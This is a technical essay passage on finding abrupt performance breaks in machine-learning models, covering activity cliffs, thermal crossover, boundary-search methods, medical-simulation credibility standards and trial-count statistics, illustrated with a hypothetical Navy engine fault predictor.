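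*GraphCliff* (2025) shows how a model can mispredict a molecule's potency when a nearly identical molecule has a very different one. On a logarithmic scale, the first molecule's true potency was −0.61, while a similar molecule in the training data measured −2.10, making it about thirty times weaker. Chemprop, a widely used network, predicted −1.29 for the first molecule, which was too close to the second molecule's value. The paper's own network, designed to preserve small structural differences, predicted −0.59. This single pair was chosen to illustrate the new method, so it helps explain the error but doesn't establish that the method reliably corrects it.

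The benchmark in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* covers 30 biological targets. *Correction to "Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs"* (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2023) revises the figures because a software bug had affected the division into training and test data, but it keeps the conclusions. Cliffs are not rare, as cliff molecules make up 25 per cent of the data for one target and 48 per cent for another. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) adds that the usual average scores do not show whether errors are concentrated among close neighbours, where users would be most inclined to trust a prediction.

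Even these cliffs depend on how the molecules are represented. *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (2026) counted them in one dataset using several reasonable representations and the same similarity cutoff. The count varied by a factor of about 50, although the molecules and their measured potencies were the same. Two molecules that are nearly identical in one representation may be far apart in another, so changing the representation can give a model the detail it needs to tell them apart.

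### Infrared images when temperatures cross

An infrared camera shows a person only if the person looks warmer or colder than the background. On a sunny day, the ground can be colder than a person at dawn and warmer by noon. At some moment in between, the contrast vanishes, an effect called thermal crossover.

Suppose a person appears to the camera at 30 °C, and the ground warms steadily from 20 °C at 8 a.m. to 40 °C at 1 p.m. A detector that needs a difference of at least 2 °C between them will fail from 10 to 11 a.m., while the ground is between 28 and 32 °C, and then recover. Tests at 8 a.m. and 1 p.m. would miss this failure. Detection may decline smoothly as the contrast shrinks, yet still disappear and return within a short time.

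Field evidence supports the mechanism but not the exact shape of the curve. *Adapting astronomical source detection software to help detect animals in thermal images* (2017) describes an experiment that inserted artificial cows and people into drone footage of British fields. Near roads, which were much hotter than the fields, the share detected fell to almost zero. In *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018), three morning flights detected 77, 81 and 100 per cent of people. Morning was the best time to fly because the ground can stay close to body temperature for several hours after noon. The flights were too few for firm conclusions.

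Trained networks have the same difficulty. *WiSARD* (2023), a dataset for wilderness search and rescue, includes a coastal scene with people on rocks of similar temperature. A network using only infrared missed the people, while one using ordinary images found them. In *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022), infrared vehicle detectors also did badly over a warm Virginia highway, though low image resolution probably contributed.

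After the crossover, a person appears darker than the ground instead of brighter. *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024) documents the same reversal between land and water at different times of day. A network trained only on morning images may therefore fail all afternoon, even when the contrast is strong.

### Outputs far from the data

What a model does once its inputs are unfamiliar depends partly on how networks are built. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant. It is roughly the best guess available to someone who can't see the input:

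$$f^*=\arg\min_{c}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(c,y_i),$$

where $L$ is here the training cost, $c$ is a constant prediction, and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the training labels. For a classifier, $f^*$ is usually the frequency of each class. The pattern held for image and text models on eight datasets, with exceptions such as inputs designed to deceive the model. Kang and colleagues explain it by the way a network passes signals from layer to layer. Unfamiliar inputs match the learned patterns poorly and produce weaker signals, so the network's built-in constants increasingly determine its output.

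This could be disastrous for the fault predictor, however reassuring it sounds. If 1 per cent of the training hours come before a failure, the constant guess is a 1 per cent chance of failure for every turbine. As conditions become less familiar, the prediction for a failing turbine might drift smoothly from 90 per cent towards 1. Once it falls below the ship's 20 per cent threshold for action, the warning stops. If 5 per cent of hours at sea precede a failure, a predictor that never gives a warning is still 95 per cent accurate. The Navy would have to plot the share of failures caught, because overall accuracy could stay high while the predictor missed them.

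Kang and colleagues suggest choosing training rewards that make the constant guess a cautious one. They gave a model 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If one answer is right a share $q$ of the time, always giving it earns $q-4(1-q)$ on average, which is positive only if $q$ exceeds 0.8. With ten equally common classes, the best constant choice is therefore to decline. But if 99 per cent of engines are sound, always answering "sound" earns 0.95 on average. The Navy would have to penalise a missed failure by more than 99 points, or balance the two classes in the training data, before the model would tend to decline on unfamiliar engines.

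A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) seems to point the other way. Under a mild condition, as an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the network's confidence approaches certainty in almost every direction, whether or not the answer is right. ReLU networks, which are common, divide the space of inputs into regions and apply a linear formula in each. The outermost regions extend to infinity, and an input that is scaled up far enough stays in one of them, where the scores of the classes normally grow at different rates. The leading score therefore pulls further ahead, which raises the confidence. With two classes, a lead of 2 means a confidence of 88 per cent, and a lead of 20 means practically 100.

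The two results are compatible. The theorem is about inputs of unlimited size, and Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have fixed limits. Kang and colleagues mostly tested images and text that were unusual but not extremely large. A model given engine readings could behave either way. It might make the constant guess for a turbine in strange but plausible conditions, but give a confident diagnosis when a broken sensor reports 9,999 °C. Limiting each input to its physically possible range is an easy way to remove the second danger. Low confidence alone would be an unreliable basis for the runtime monitors that a ship might carry.

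### Lost cues and real jumps

Losing a shortcut is a likely cause of cliffs because it can make many cases fail at the same threshold. Li and colleagues studied the noisy digits with a method that highlights the parts of an image that influence a network. A network with standard training relied on small local details, which noise quickly destroys, while one that held up better relied on the digit's overall shape. Both were highly accurate on clean digits. Similarly, an engine predictor that had learned the Air Force's download schedule would lose that cue all at once when used at sea.

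Averaging over many shortcuts can make the decline in performance more gradual, and so can training on examples in which the cue is missing. Neither helps when the world itself changes abruptly. Ice can begin to form in an engine's intake when the air cools by a degree or two, and the same pressure reading may then indicate a blockage instead of a healthy engine. A model trained on readings from above and below the temperature at which ice forms can learn the difference. If all its data come from warmer air, its performance may show no sudden change until ice forms.

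## Finding where performance changes abruptly

To look for a break, a tester needs a finished model and a way to change the conditions by known amounts. For the Navy's fault predictor, engineers could take labelled readings from failing engines, adjust them to simulate slightly more humid air, and record the share of failures the model still catches. After repeating this at many humidity levels, the Navy can check the resulting curve for a break, which it defines as a fall of more than $D$ within a width $w$.

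### Changing one condition at a time

Researchers developed this kind of sweep mostly on photographs. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a copy of a standard test set with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five levels of severity. Its main score averages a model's errors over the five levels, which is convenient for ranking models but hides abrupt changes. Error rates of 11, 16, 21, 26 and 31 per cent average 21 per cent, and so do rates of 5, 5, 5, 45 and 45 per cent. The levels also aren't physical units, so a pilot can't work out what visibility to avoid from an abrupt change between fog levels 3 and 4.

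Newer tools model the sensor. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes the company's Natural Robustness Toolkit as a platform for "validated, sensor-specific perturbations" of images. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) lists the toolkit among its test tools in *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), and says it uses sensor models to make operationally realistic changes. With such a model, a tester can vary a physical quantity such as a camera's altitude and report the height in metres at which performance changes abruptly.

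The toolkit focuses on computer vision, so the Navy would have to write its own equivalent for engine readings. A drifting sensor is easy to imitate by adding a growing error to its output. The standard-day formulas account for temperature and pressure, but not for salt.

### How many settings, and how many engines at each

The predictor could catch 95 per cent of failures at both 40 and 60 per cent humidity and still miss most of them at 50, much as the infrared detector missed people when the ground was near body temperature. Testing at more settings makes the untested gaps smaller, but no finite number of tests removes them. The tester can draw conclusions about the gaps only by assuming a limit on how fast performance can change between settings.

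Let $L$ be that limit, in percentage points per unit of humidity. (Here it is the steepest slope the curve actually has, which may exceed the steepest slope a captain would tolerate.) If performance is $p$ at two settings a distance $h$ apart, then at a distance $s$ from the first it is at least $p-Ls$, and at least $p-L(h-s)$ because of the second. The higher of these two floors applies, and it is lowest halfway between the settings, where

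$$P_{\min}=p-\frac{Lh}{2}.$$

If performance is 95 per cent at every tested setting, then with $L=0.5$ and tests 20 points apart, it can't fall below 95 − (0.5 × 10) = 90 per cent between them. With $L=5$, the same guarantee requires a test every 2 points.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the value of $L$, which tests can't establish. The steepest slope measured so far is a lower bound on $L$, because performance may change faster between the tested points. Engineering knowledge is a better guide. An engineer who knows the temperature at which ice forms in an intake knows that no modest $L$ applies there, and can place tests on both sides of that temperature.

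Each setting also needs enough trials. Telling a 90 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one takes about 199 trials at each setting, if the tester accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference. Each trial requires a failing engine, so testing 64 levels of humidity with fresh engines at each would take 12,736 of them. Larger differences take far fewer trials to detect, with about 32 at each setting needed to tell 90 per cent from 60.

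Recalculating the readings also reduces the number of engines needed, because the same engines can be tested at every setting. If extra humidity only turns right answers into wrong ones, about 80 failing engines are enough to detect a fall in right answers from 90 to 80 per cent. But a tester who compares each of 64 settings with the next at the 5 per cent level should expect about three false alarms even if performance never changes, so any apparent break needs checking on engines not used to find it.

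### Several conditions at once

A separate sweep of each condition can miss a break that requires two of them together. Suppose the predictor catches these shares of failures:

| | Low power | High power |
|---|---|---|
| Dry air | 97% | 95% |
| Humid air | 96% | 60% |

Starting from dry air and low power, one sweep would find a loss of 1 point from humidity and another a loss of 2 points from power. Adding the losses predicts 94 per cent for humid air at high power. The true figure is 34 points lower, and statisticians call that difference an interaction:

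$$60-96-95+97=-34.$$

The direct remedy is a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of values. For 18 conditions with two values each, that is $2^{18}=262{,}144$ tests. A fractional factorial design tests a selected subset of these combinations, and can still measure the effects of single conditions and pairs if interactions among larger groups are small. A covering array needs even fewer tests because it applies combinatorial coverage to the choice of tests, ensuring only that every pair of values from different conditions appears in at least one test. Eight tests are enough for 18 two-valued conditions. However, if performance is poor in one of them, any of the 153 pairs of values in that test could be responsible.

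Designs with two values per condition test only the extremes, so they would miss the infrared failure in mid-morning. Space-filling designs also spread tests through the interior of the space. A Latin hypercube with 100 tests divides each condition's range into 100 slices and tests each slice once. A Sobol sequence places each new test where earlier tests are sparse. Both designs fix the tests in advance, so they test regions where performance is steady as heavily as regions where it collapses.

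### Halving the interval

If the Navy mainly wants to know the humidity at which the predictor falls below a limit, such as 90 per cent, it doesn't need the whole curve. Bisection finds a single crossing by repeatedly testing the middle of the interval that must contain it. For example, if the model is known to pass at step 0 of a 64-step scale and fail at step 64, and the crossing lies between steps 41 and 42, the tester tries steps 32 (pass), 48 (fail), 40 (pass), 44 (fail), 42 (fail) and 41 (pass). With 199 fresh engines per test, these six tests use 1,194 engines, whereas 64 tests would use 12,736.

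The saving depends on performance crossing the limit only once. If performance falls below the limit, recovers and falls again, bisection will find one of the three crossings and miss the other two. Bisection also needs one endpoint that passes and one that fails, so it can't start on the infrared detector, which passes at both the start and the end of the morning.

Chance errors usually do little harm. The early tests are usually far from the crossing, where the result is clear, and an error in one of the last tests shifts the answer by only a step or two. But if the curve stays near the limit over a long stretch, an error in the first test can send the search into the wrong half.

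Performance can cross the limit without changing abruptly. If the model catches 91 per cent of failures at step 41 and 89 per cent at step 42, the decline is gentle and the limit happens to lie between those two figures. The tester has to measure performance on both sides of the crossing to tell whether the change is abrupt.

### Letting a statistical model choose the next test

With several conditions, the crossing becomes a line or surface that separates acceptable conditions from unacceptable ones. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, trace such a surface with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of all the reasonably smooth functions that agree with the results so far. For any untested setting $x$ it gives a predicted performance $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near tested settings and larger far from them.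 The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a limit $h$, a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a list of candidate settings.
2. Compute a confidence interval for each candidate, $\mu(x)\pm b\,\sigma(x)$, and keep only the part that agrees with all its earlier intervals.
3. Classify a setting as above the limit if its whole interval is above $h-\epsilon$, and as below if its whole interval is below $h+\epsilon$.
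4. Test the unclassified setting whose interval extends furthest on both sides of the limit, update the Gaussian process, and return to step 2 until every setting has a class.

A slightly older rule, called straddle, uses only the latest interval and picks the setting with the highest value of

$$1.96\,\sigma(x)-|\mu(x)-h|.$$

With a limit of 90 per cent, the rule might compare three levels of humidity like this:

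| Humidity | Predicted performance | Standard deviation | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 96% | 2 | −2.1 |
| 55% | 91% | 3 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 80% | 6 | 1.8 |

The next test is run at 55 per cent humidity. At 70 per cent the prediction is less certain, but it is much further from the limit. At 45 per cent the score is negative, which means the interval lies entirely on one side of the limit, so another test there would add little.

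Gotovos and colleagues tried both rules on the delay in reaching 1,568 internet servers and on algae measurements from Lake Zurich. The two did about equally well, and both clearly beat the common practice of testing wherever the prediction is least certain. On the lake, where the instrument had to travel between measurements, choosing one location at a time required more than six times as much travel as planning 30 at once to reach the same high accuracy. A ship that has to sail to find humid air would face the same problem.

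If performance behaves like a draw from the assumed Gaussian process, then with high probability the method classifies every setting correctly for a limit within $\epsilon$ of the chosen one. Gotovos and colleagues call estimating the surface from a few samples with no assumptions "a hopeless endeavor". The Gaussian process assumption serves the same purpose as $L$ above, but is less strict.

Later work adapts the method to problems a tester would meet. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation Using Gaussian Processes* (Zanette and colleagues, 2018) tries to find the largest region that is above the limit with high probability, which is close to what an authority wants when drawing an operating envelope. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) handles tests that give only a pass or fail. *An $(\epsilon,\delta)$-accurate level set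 estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) addresses when to stop testing, and *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (2026) addresses problems with many variables. The 2026 paper suggests a very small $\epsilon$ for safety-critical uses and a larger one where saving tests matters more.

Smooth statistical models are poorly suited to finding jumps, however. If performance drops straight from 95 to 60 per cent, no setting has a performance of 90, but a smooth curve through the results will show a gradual decline. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, therefore discard the scores and keep only whether each test was above or below the limit. They fit a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a dividing surface between the two groups, then generate many points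 along that surface and test a well-spaced selection of them. They report that, in simulations whose output jumps, classification located boundaries better than Gaussian processes did.

Their simpler experiments show that greedy searches can do worse than random testing. On two winding boundaries, with a budget of 150 tests, always testing the points closest to the current estimate left larger errors in the boundary's position, because the search missed whole stretches of it. On the most winding boundary, random tests were the best choice at the start.

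Betti and colleagues assume that repeating a test gives the same result. This is true of a fixed predictor on a fixed set of recalculated readings, but not of sea trials.

### Performance boundaries of underwater vehicles

Level-set estimation needs a limit chosen in advance. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, looks instead for performance boundaries, where a small change in a scenario changes the kind of outcome. Mullins tested unmanned underwater vehicles that had to visit several areas, avoid obstacles and return before their power ran out. In one simulated mission, moving an obstacle by 0.01 units determined whether the vehicle collided or returned safely.

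The search begins with a batch of random scenarios. It then proposes many new ones and looks at each proposal's nearest neighbours among the scenarios already run. If $\sigma_K$ measures how much the neighbours' outcomes vary and $d_K$ is their average distance, the proposal's score is

$$\sigma_K^{\,g}\,d_K^{\,v},$$

where $g$ and $v$ set the balance between the two. The highest-scoring proposals form the next batch. A scenario scores well only if its neighbours disagree and are far away, so the score falls as tests accumulate around a boundary, and the search moves on. At the end, the software pairs neighbouring scenarios that had different outcomes. An engineer can compare the two members of a pair to see which small change mattered.

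On an artificial problem with two variables, the search covered the boundaries in under 1,000 tests. With three variables, it needed more than 10,000 tests to cover 90 per cent of them, and by then the other methods had covered about half as much. Adding variables with no effect on the outcome made the search perform only as well as a Sobol sequence, until Mullins weighted each variable by its estimated importance.

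The largest trial used a simulated mission with 18 variables and a million runs for each method, of which about 850,000 to 880,000 were valid. Compared with the Sobol sequence, the weighted search brought the average test about 10 per cent closer to a boundary. It also increased the share of tests on each of the less common boundaries by at least half. The gain is useful on the less common boundaries but small overall for so many runs.

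Random variation further reduces the advantage of adaptive search. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, added drifting navigation and irregular currents to the simulation, so the same scenario could succeed on one run and fail on the next. In artificial tests with adjustable blur, the adaptive search became less precise as the boundaries widened. Once outcomes were uncertain everywhere, it spread its tests as evenly as the Sobol sequence does. Adaptive search is therefore most useful when breaks are sharp, which are the breaks the Navy most needs to find.

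These vehicles followed hand-written rules, but the search uses only inputs and outcomes, so it would work on a trained model too. Because the search looks for failures, the share of its tests that fail does not measure how often the system would fail in service. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, by Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, describes a method from the self-driving car company Waymo that searches for failures and estimates their rate at the same time.

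### Frontiers of image classifiers

For a network that processes images, a tester can rarely list the relevant conditions in advance. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) search directly for pairs of similar inputs where the network handles one correctly and the other incorrectly. They call the set of these pairs the frontier of behaviours. Their tool, DeepJanus, represents a handwritten digit as a few smooth curves and makes small random changes to the curves' control points, so that the results still look like handwriting.

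Each input gets a value $v$, the network's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any wrong answer. For a pair of inputs, the product $v_1v_2$ is negative only when the network gets one right and the other wrong. The search favours pairs that have a low product, are close together, and differ from the pairs already found. For driving, the input is a simulated road and $v$ measures how far inside its lane the car stays.

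A frontier is harmless if it lies among inputs the system will never receive, so Riccio and Tonella checked whether the inputs it handled wrongly were realistic. People judged this for the digits, and a road counted as realistic if its bends were no tighter than US highway guidelines allow at the car's speed.

| System | How the two versions differed | Realistic failures at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
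| Digits, 99% accurate | Usual learning rate | 69 of 90 |
| Digits, 84% accurate | Learning rate a thousand times smaller | 82 of 90 |
| Driving, better version | Trained on many kinds of road | 1 of 142 |
| Driving, worse version | Trained on one wavy road | 56 of 229 |

The better driving network left its lane almost only on roads that engineers should not build. The better digit network still failed on many recognisable digits, although people were much less confident about these than about the ones the worse network failed on. Each run of the digit search produced roughly 400,000 altered images, which a small network can process quickly. The driving search used only about 1,200 altered roads per run because each required a simulated drive.

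The Navy would need a similar way to generate only physically possible engine readings. Changing each sensor's value independently would soon produce combinations such as a hot turbine inlet with a cold exhaust, and an abrupt change in performance there would not matter on a ship.

### Whether the data or the model is responsible

An abrupt change in one model's performance may come from the dataset or from the model, and the table above has an example of each. The two driving networks had the same design and training settings, so the difference between 1 and 56 realistic failures probably comes from their data. The two digit networks learned from the same images, so the images don't explain the worse one's extra failures. However, Riccio and Tonella compared just two individual networks in each case, so part of either difference could come from the networks' random starting values.

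To tell the two apart, the Navy could train several kinds of model on the same engine readings, such as decision trees, a simple linear model and two different neural networks, each from several random starts. It would then run the same search on all of them and compare where their performance changes abruptly.

| Where the break appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In every kind of model, at about the same conditions | The data lack something, or the readings no longer contain the answer |
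| In one kind of model, whatever its random start | The design of that model or its training method |
| In some random starts only | The data leave the behaviour open (underspecification) |

The first row still covers two situations. The dataset may have no examples from humid air, or the humidity may have disabled a sensor, in which case no dataset could help. Adding some labelled readings from beyond the break and retraining should show which is true. If the break disappears, the original data were the problem, but if it stays, the models probably need another sensor.

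Each model must also have its own data preparation, as far as possible. If a shared program clips every temperature above 45 °C, the performance of all the models will change abruptly at 45 °C for a reason unrelated to the dataset.

Breaks that depend on the random start are easy to miss. If three starts in ten produce a particular break, a test of five models will miss it about 17 per cent of the time. Differences between designs can also be large, as they were for the noisy digits. An accreditation report that locates a break should therefore include the number and kinds of models that had it there.

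### Checking simulated breaks at sea

Nearly all these searches use simulated or altered inputs, because causing thousands of real failures is impractical. The abrupt changes they find may therefore be artifacts of the simulation. Mullins reports one of the few direct checks for this, at a US Navy test site at Keyport in November 2017.

The team had 120,000 simulated scenarios and time for only 24 runs in the water. They chose five pairs of scenarios, with the two in each pair on opposite sides of a boundary. Before the trials, they simulated 2,000 slightly altered versions of each chosen scenario. Most of the chosen scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the first search had indicated, and some were next to boundaries it had missed.

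In the water, the tidal forecasts had almost no relation to the actual currents, and the vehicle didn't travel at its simulated speed. Two of the five pairs behaved as predicted, though rough weather limited one of them to a single run. In a third, the vehicle changed its behaviour as intended but then took a different route. In the other two, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary. The team moved the scenarios in each of these pairs further apart by changing the starting fuel or the time allowed for a transmission. The predicted change then appeared, although in one case the vehicle still turned back earlier than in the simulation.

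So the simulation correctly predicted which breaks existed but put some of them in the wrong place. Mullins treats the error as a shift of all the breaks in the same direction, so the Navy could run a few real tests on either side of one predicted break, measure how far off the prediction was, and correct the others before testing further. This works only if one cause, such as an error in speed, explains most of the difference.

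Quick simulations can also narrow the search before more realistic ones confirm what it finds. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, propose combining tests at several levels of realism. They consider many methods from machine-learning research inadequate for defence programmes, where one organisation develops the system and another tests it. If the Navy's testers had the finished predictor but not the training code, they could search the predictor for breaks but couldn't train the other models needed to explain them.

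The Keyport trials were run only at places that the simulation had marked as boundaries, so they could not have revealed an abrupt change in performance that the simulation lacked. For example, if the Navy had simulated its turbines with clean air, the simulation would lack a failure caused by salt.

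## What further testing a new mission requires

Once the Navy knows where a model trained on the engine readings fails, it can apply for its own accreditation. The authority must then decide which Air Force reports it can accept and which tests the Navy still has to run. The most developed procedure for this decision comes from medical simulation, where engineers often cannot check their predictions on living patients.

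### Borrowed evidence in medical simulation

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer simulations of medical devices. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. Engineers write down the question they want to answer and the context of use, which is the simulation's role in answering it. They then rate the risk of relying on the simulation, based on how much it influences the decision compared with other evidence and how much harm a wrong decision would do. The risk determines how strong the evidence from verification and validation has to be. Finally, the engineers judge how relevant that evidence is to the context of use, which the standard calls applicability.

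A second use of the same simulation needs its own assessment. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies the standard to two uses of one model. One is checking whether a design change, such as a different number of holes, weakens a plate. The other is predicting the strength of plates with new shapes.

Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues (2017), researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration and Sandia National Laboratories, break the judgement of applicability into a step-by-step series of narrower questions in *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models*. Luraghi, Bridio and colleagues (2021), in *Applicability analysis to evaluate credibility of an In Silico Thrombectomy procedure*, answer these questions for a simulated stroke treatment, in which a doctor pulls a clot out of a brain artery with a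 device called a stent-retriever. The last column below adapts the twelve steps to the engine readings.

| Step | Simulated clot removal | Engine readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question | Will this device remove this clot? | Can someone train a good fault predictor for ships on these data? |
| 2. Describe the new use and its model | Hundreds of varied patients, each with a simulation | Ships' turbines, and the model the Navy plans to train |
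| 3. List the old evidence and pick the main item | Five sets of bench tests, chiefly one in a silicone copy of brain arteries | Data checks and test scores, chiefly the score on held-out aircraft engines |
| 4. Describe the main evidence and its model | One device and one type of clot, in warm salt water | Aircraft engines, and the Air Force's model |
| 5. List what stays the same in the model | Equations, materials, stages of the procedure | Data version, preparation, training method |
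| 6. List what changes in the model | Artery shape, device, clot | Labels, added ship data, alarm threshold |
| 7. List what differs in reality | Living arteries, blood | Salt, shaft vibration, denser air |
| 8. Check each unchanged part against each difference | Can the simulation still leave out the fluid? | Do the old readings still mean the same thing? |
| 9. Check each change to the model | Do other tests cover the other devices? | Do the added data help without causing new errors? |
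| 10. Justify any change in what the model predicts | No change | Failure within six weeks instead of fifty flying hours |
| 11. Look for anything missing | Suction, flowing blood | Salt readings |
| 12. Make an overall judgement | Credible for virtual trials | Approve, limit, ask for more data, or refuse |

The method works best on the question about fluid. Luraghi and colleagues leave the fluid out of both simulations because the salt water in the bench test was stationary and, in patients, a balloon stops the blood during the removal. They add that a treatment with flowing blood or suction would need a new analysis.

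All three of their bench tests of the whole procedure used the same device and a clot rich in red blood cells. Their evidence for other devices and clots is weaker because it comes from tests of the separate parts, such as squeezing clots and releasing each device from its tube. A simulation's equations describe how such parts interact, which gives engineers some reason to combine the results, but the whole procedure might still fail in a way that no test of a part would reveal.

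### Applying the steps to a training dataset

A trained model has no such equations to rely on. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) separates models based on physical principles from data-driven ones because the two need different methods of evaluation.

First, the meaning of "the same model" changes. Luraghi and colleagues could keep their equations and change the artery. If the Navy trains on the same readings, it keeps the examples and perhaps the training method but gets new parameters, so the Air Force's test score is evidence about a different model. The Navy should train several models and report how much they vary.

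Checking the unchanged parts also requires experiments, whereas a simulation engineer might be able to reason from mechanics. Nobody can deduce from the training method whether a model will work under shaft vibration. The Navy can check the dataset's coverage, withhold a condition from training to see how much it matters, and run a small test at sea.

The existing checks on labels and units still apply, but reports that the data represent the mission have to be redone for the new one. Existing performance scores are only a forecast of performance in the new mission, and testing there may show that the forecast is wrong.

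### The case for always testing locally

Medical researchers have argued that a forecast of this kind is never enough. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain that patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. They recommend a local study before any hospital starts using a model. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may wrongly take the word "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use.

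Evidence from hospitals shows that models can perform much worse on outside data. Many of these studies report a c-statistic, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not; guessing scores 0.5. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median score was 0.76 on the data used to develop them and 0.64 on outside data. About a third of the drop occurred because the outside patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

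Another of their examples resembles the Air Force's download schedule. A network that detected hip fractures in X-rays scored 0.78. The score fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52 when they also matched the scanner and the priority of the doctor's order, so the network had apparently learned a good deal about how the hospital worked.

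Even after a model gets good results in many places, its performance in a new place could fall within a wide range. Researchers tested a model that predicts death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average c-statistic was 0.77, but the range expected in a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. The expected range for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice the number predicted.

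The main argument against always testing locally is the time needed to collect enough cases. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If a fleet has two turbine failures a year, collecting 100 would take 50 years. Sometimes testing is impossible. *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia* could test only 24 of 131 published models because of poor reporting and missing measurements, and *Bronchopulmonary dysplasia prediction models* could test only 6 of 53 models of a lung disease in premature babies.

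This objection is a strong argument against requiring a full study everywhere, but a weak one against requiring some local testing. The COVID-19 figures suggest that even a small study could catch the worst mismatches. Where failures are too rare for such a study, the authority can reduce the model's influence, for example by letting it prompt extra inspections but never cancel a scheduled one. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* similarly finds no model for infections in dialysis patients ready for routine use, but would allow some as research tools under strict supervision and with local calibration.

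### The independent test set

Local testers need data that the developers have never seen. DoD Manual 5000.101 adds an independent test set to the usual training, validation and test sets. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set to evaluate the model consistently. Testers withhold the independent set from developers, and it must have no items in common with the other three.

The independent set must represent real operations, use existing scenarios such as defence planning scenarios, and allow for faulty inputs. It may contain real data, synthetic data or both. DoD wants it to take account of familiar, in-distribution samples and to include new, out-of-distribution ones that show how the model performs as conditions change.

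The manual gives no proportion for the mix of familiar and new readings, so testers should report the scores for each separately. Otherwise a good score on many familiar readings could hide a poor score on the new ones. The familiar readings are still useful because a poor score on them would point to a fault in the installation or training, whatever the mission.

DoD also expects the set to grow and become more comprehensive, in ways defined in the requirements and test plans. Testers need new data to cover new conditions and to replace readings that no longer test the model fairly. If testers tell the developers which readings the model got wrong, and the developers fix those cases, later scores on the same readings will be too high. The testers should then move those readings to the shared data and collect replacements.

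DoD's examples of ways to judge whether testing is adequate include the similarity between test and training data and the presence of the combinations of features found in operations. Neither gives the number of trials needed.

### How many trials

If a model fails in a share $p$ of cases, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate above $p$ with 95 per cent confidence, a tester makes that chance no more than 0.05:

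$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p=0.01$ the answer is 299. Allowing one failure takes more trials for the same conclusion.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The longer test is less likely to reject a good model. A model whose true failure rate is one in a thousand has a 74 per cent chance of passing the 299-trial test, which allows no failures, and a 92 per cent chance of passing the 473-trial test, which allows one.

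Testing six conditions separately takes 6 × 299 = 1,794 trials. Spreading 299 trials over all six leaves only about 50 for each, and 50 trials without a failure support an upper limit of 5.8 per cent on the failure rate in that condition. The pooled result limits only the average failure rate for that mix of conditions, and the rate in one of them could be much higher.

Even 1,794 trials give 95 per cent confidence only for each condition separately. If the true rate were just above 1 per cent in all six conditions, the chance of at least one wrong pass would be about 26 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident about all six together, testers need 477 trials in each, or 2,862 in total.

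The trials also have to be independent. Twelve photographs of one volunteer on one evening are closer to one trial than to twelve.

The acceptable rate depends on the consequences of an error. Let $C$ be the cost of an error that nobody corrects, $s$ the share of the model's errors that nobody else catches, and $B$ the average loss per case that the user can tolerate. Then

$$p_{\max}=\frac{B}{sC}.$$

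In the earlier example, a missed fault cost the Air Force workshop 20 units and the ship 40. Suppose both can tolerate an average loss of 0.4 units per failing engine and nobody else would catch a missed fault. The workshop can then accept a miss rate of 2 per cent and the ship only 1 per cent. Doubling the cost of a miss doubles the size of the test, from 149 failing engines to 299. A second inspection that catches half the misses would bring the ship's test back to 149.

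### From desert daylight to woodland at dusk

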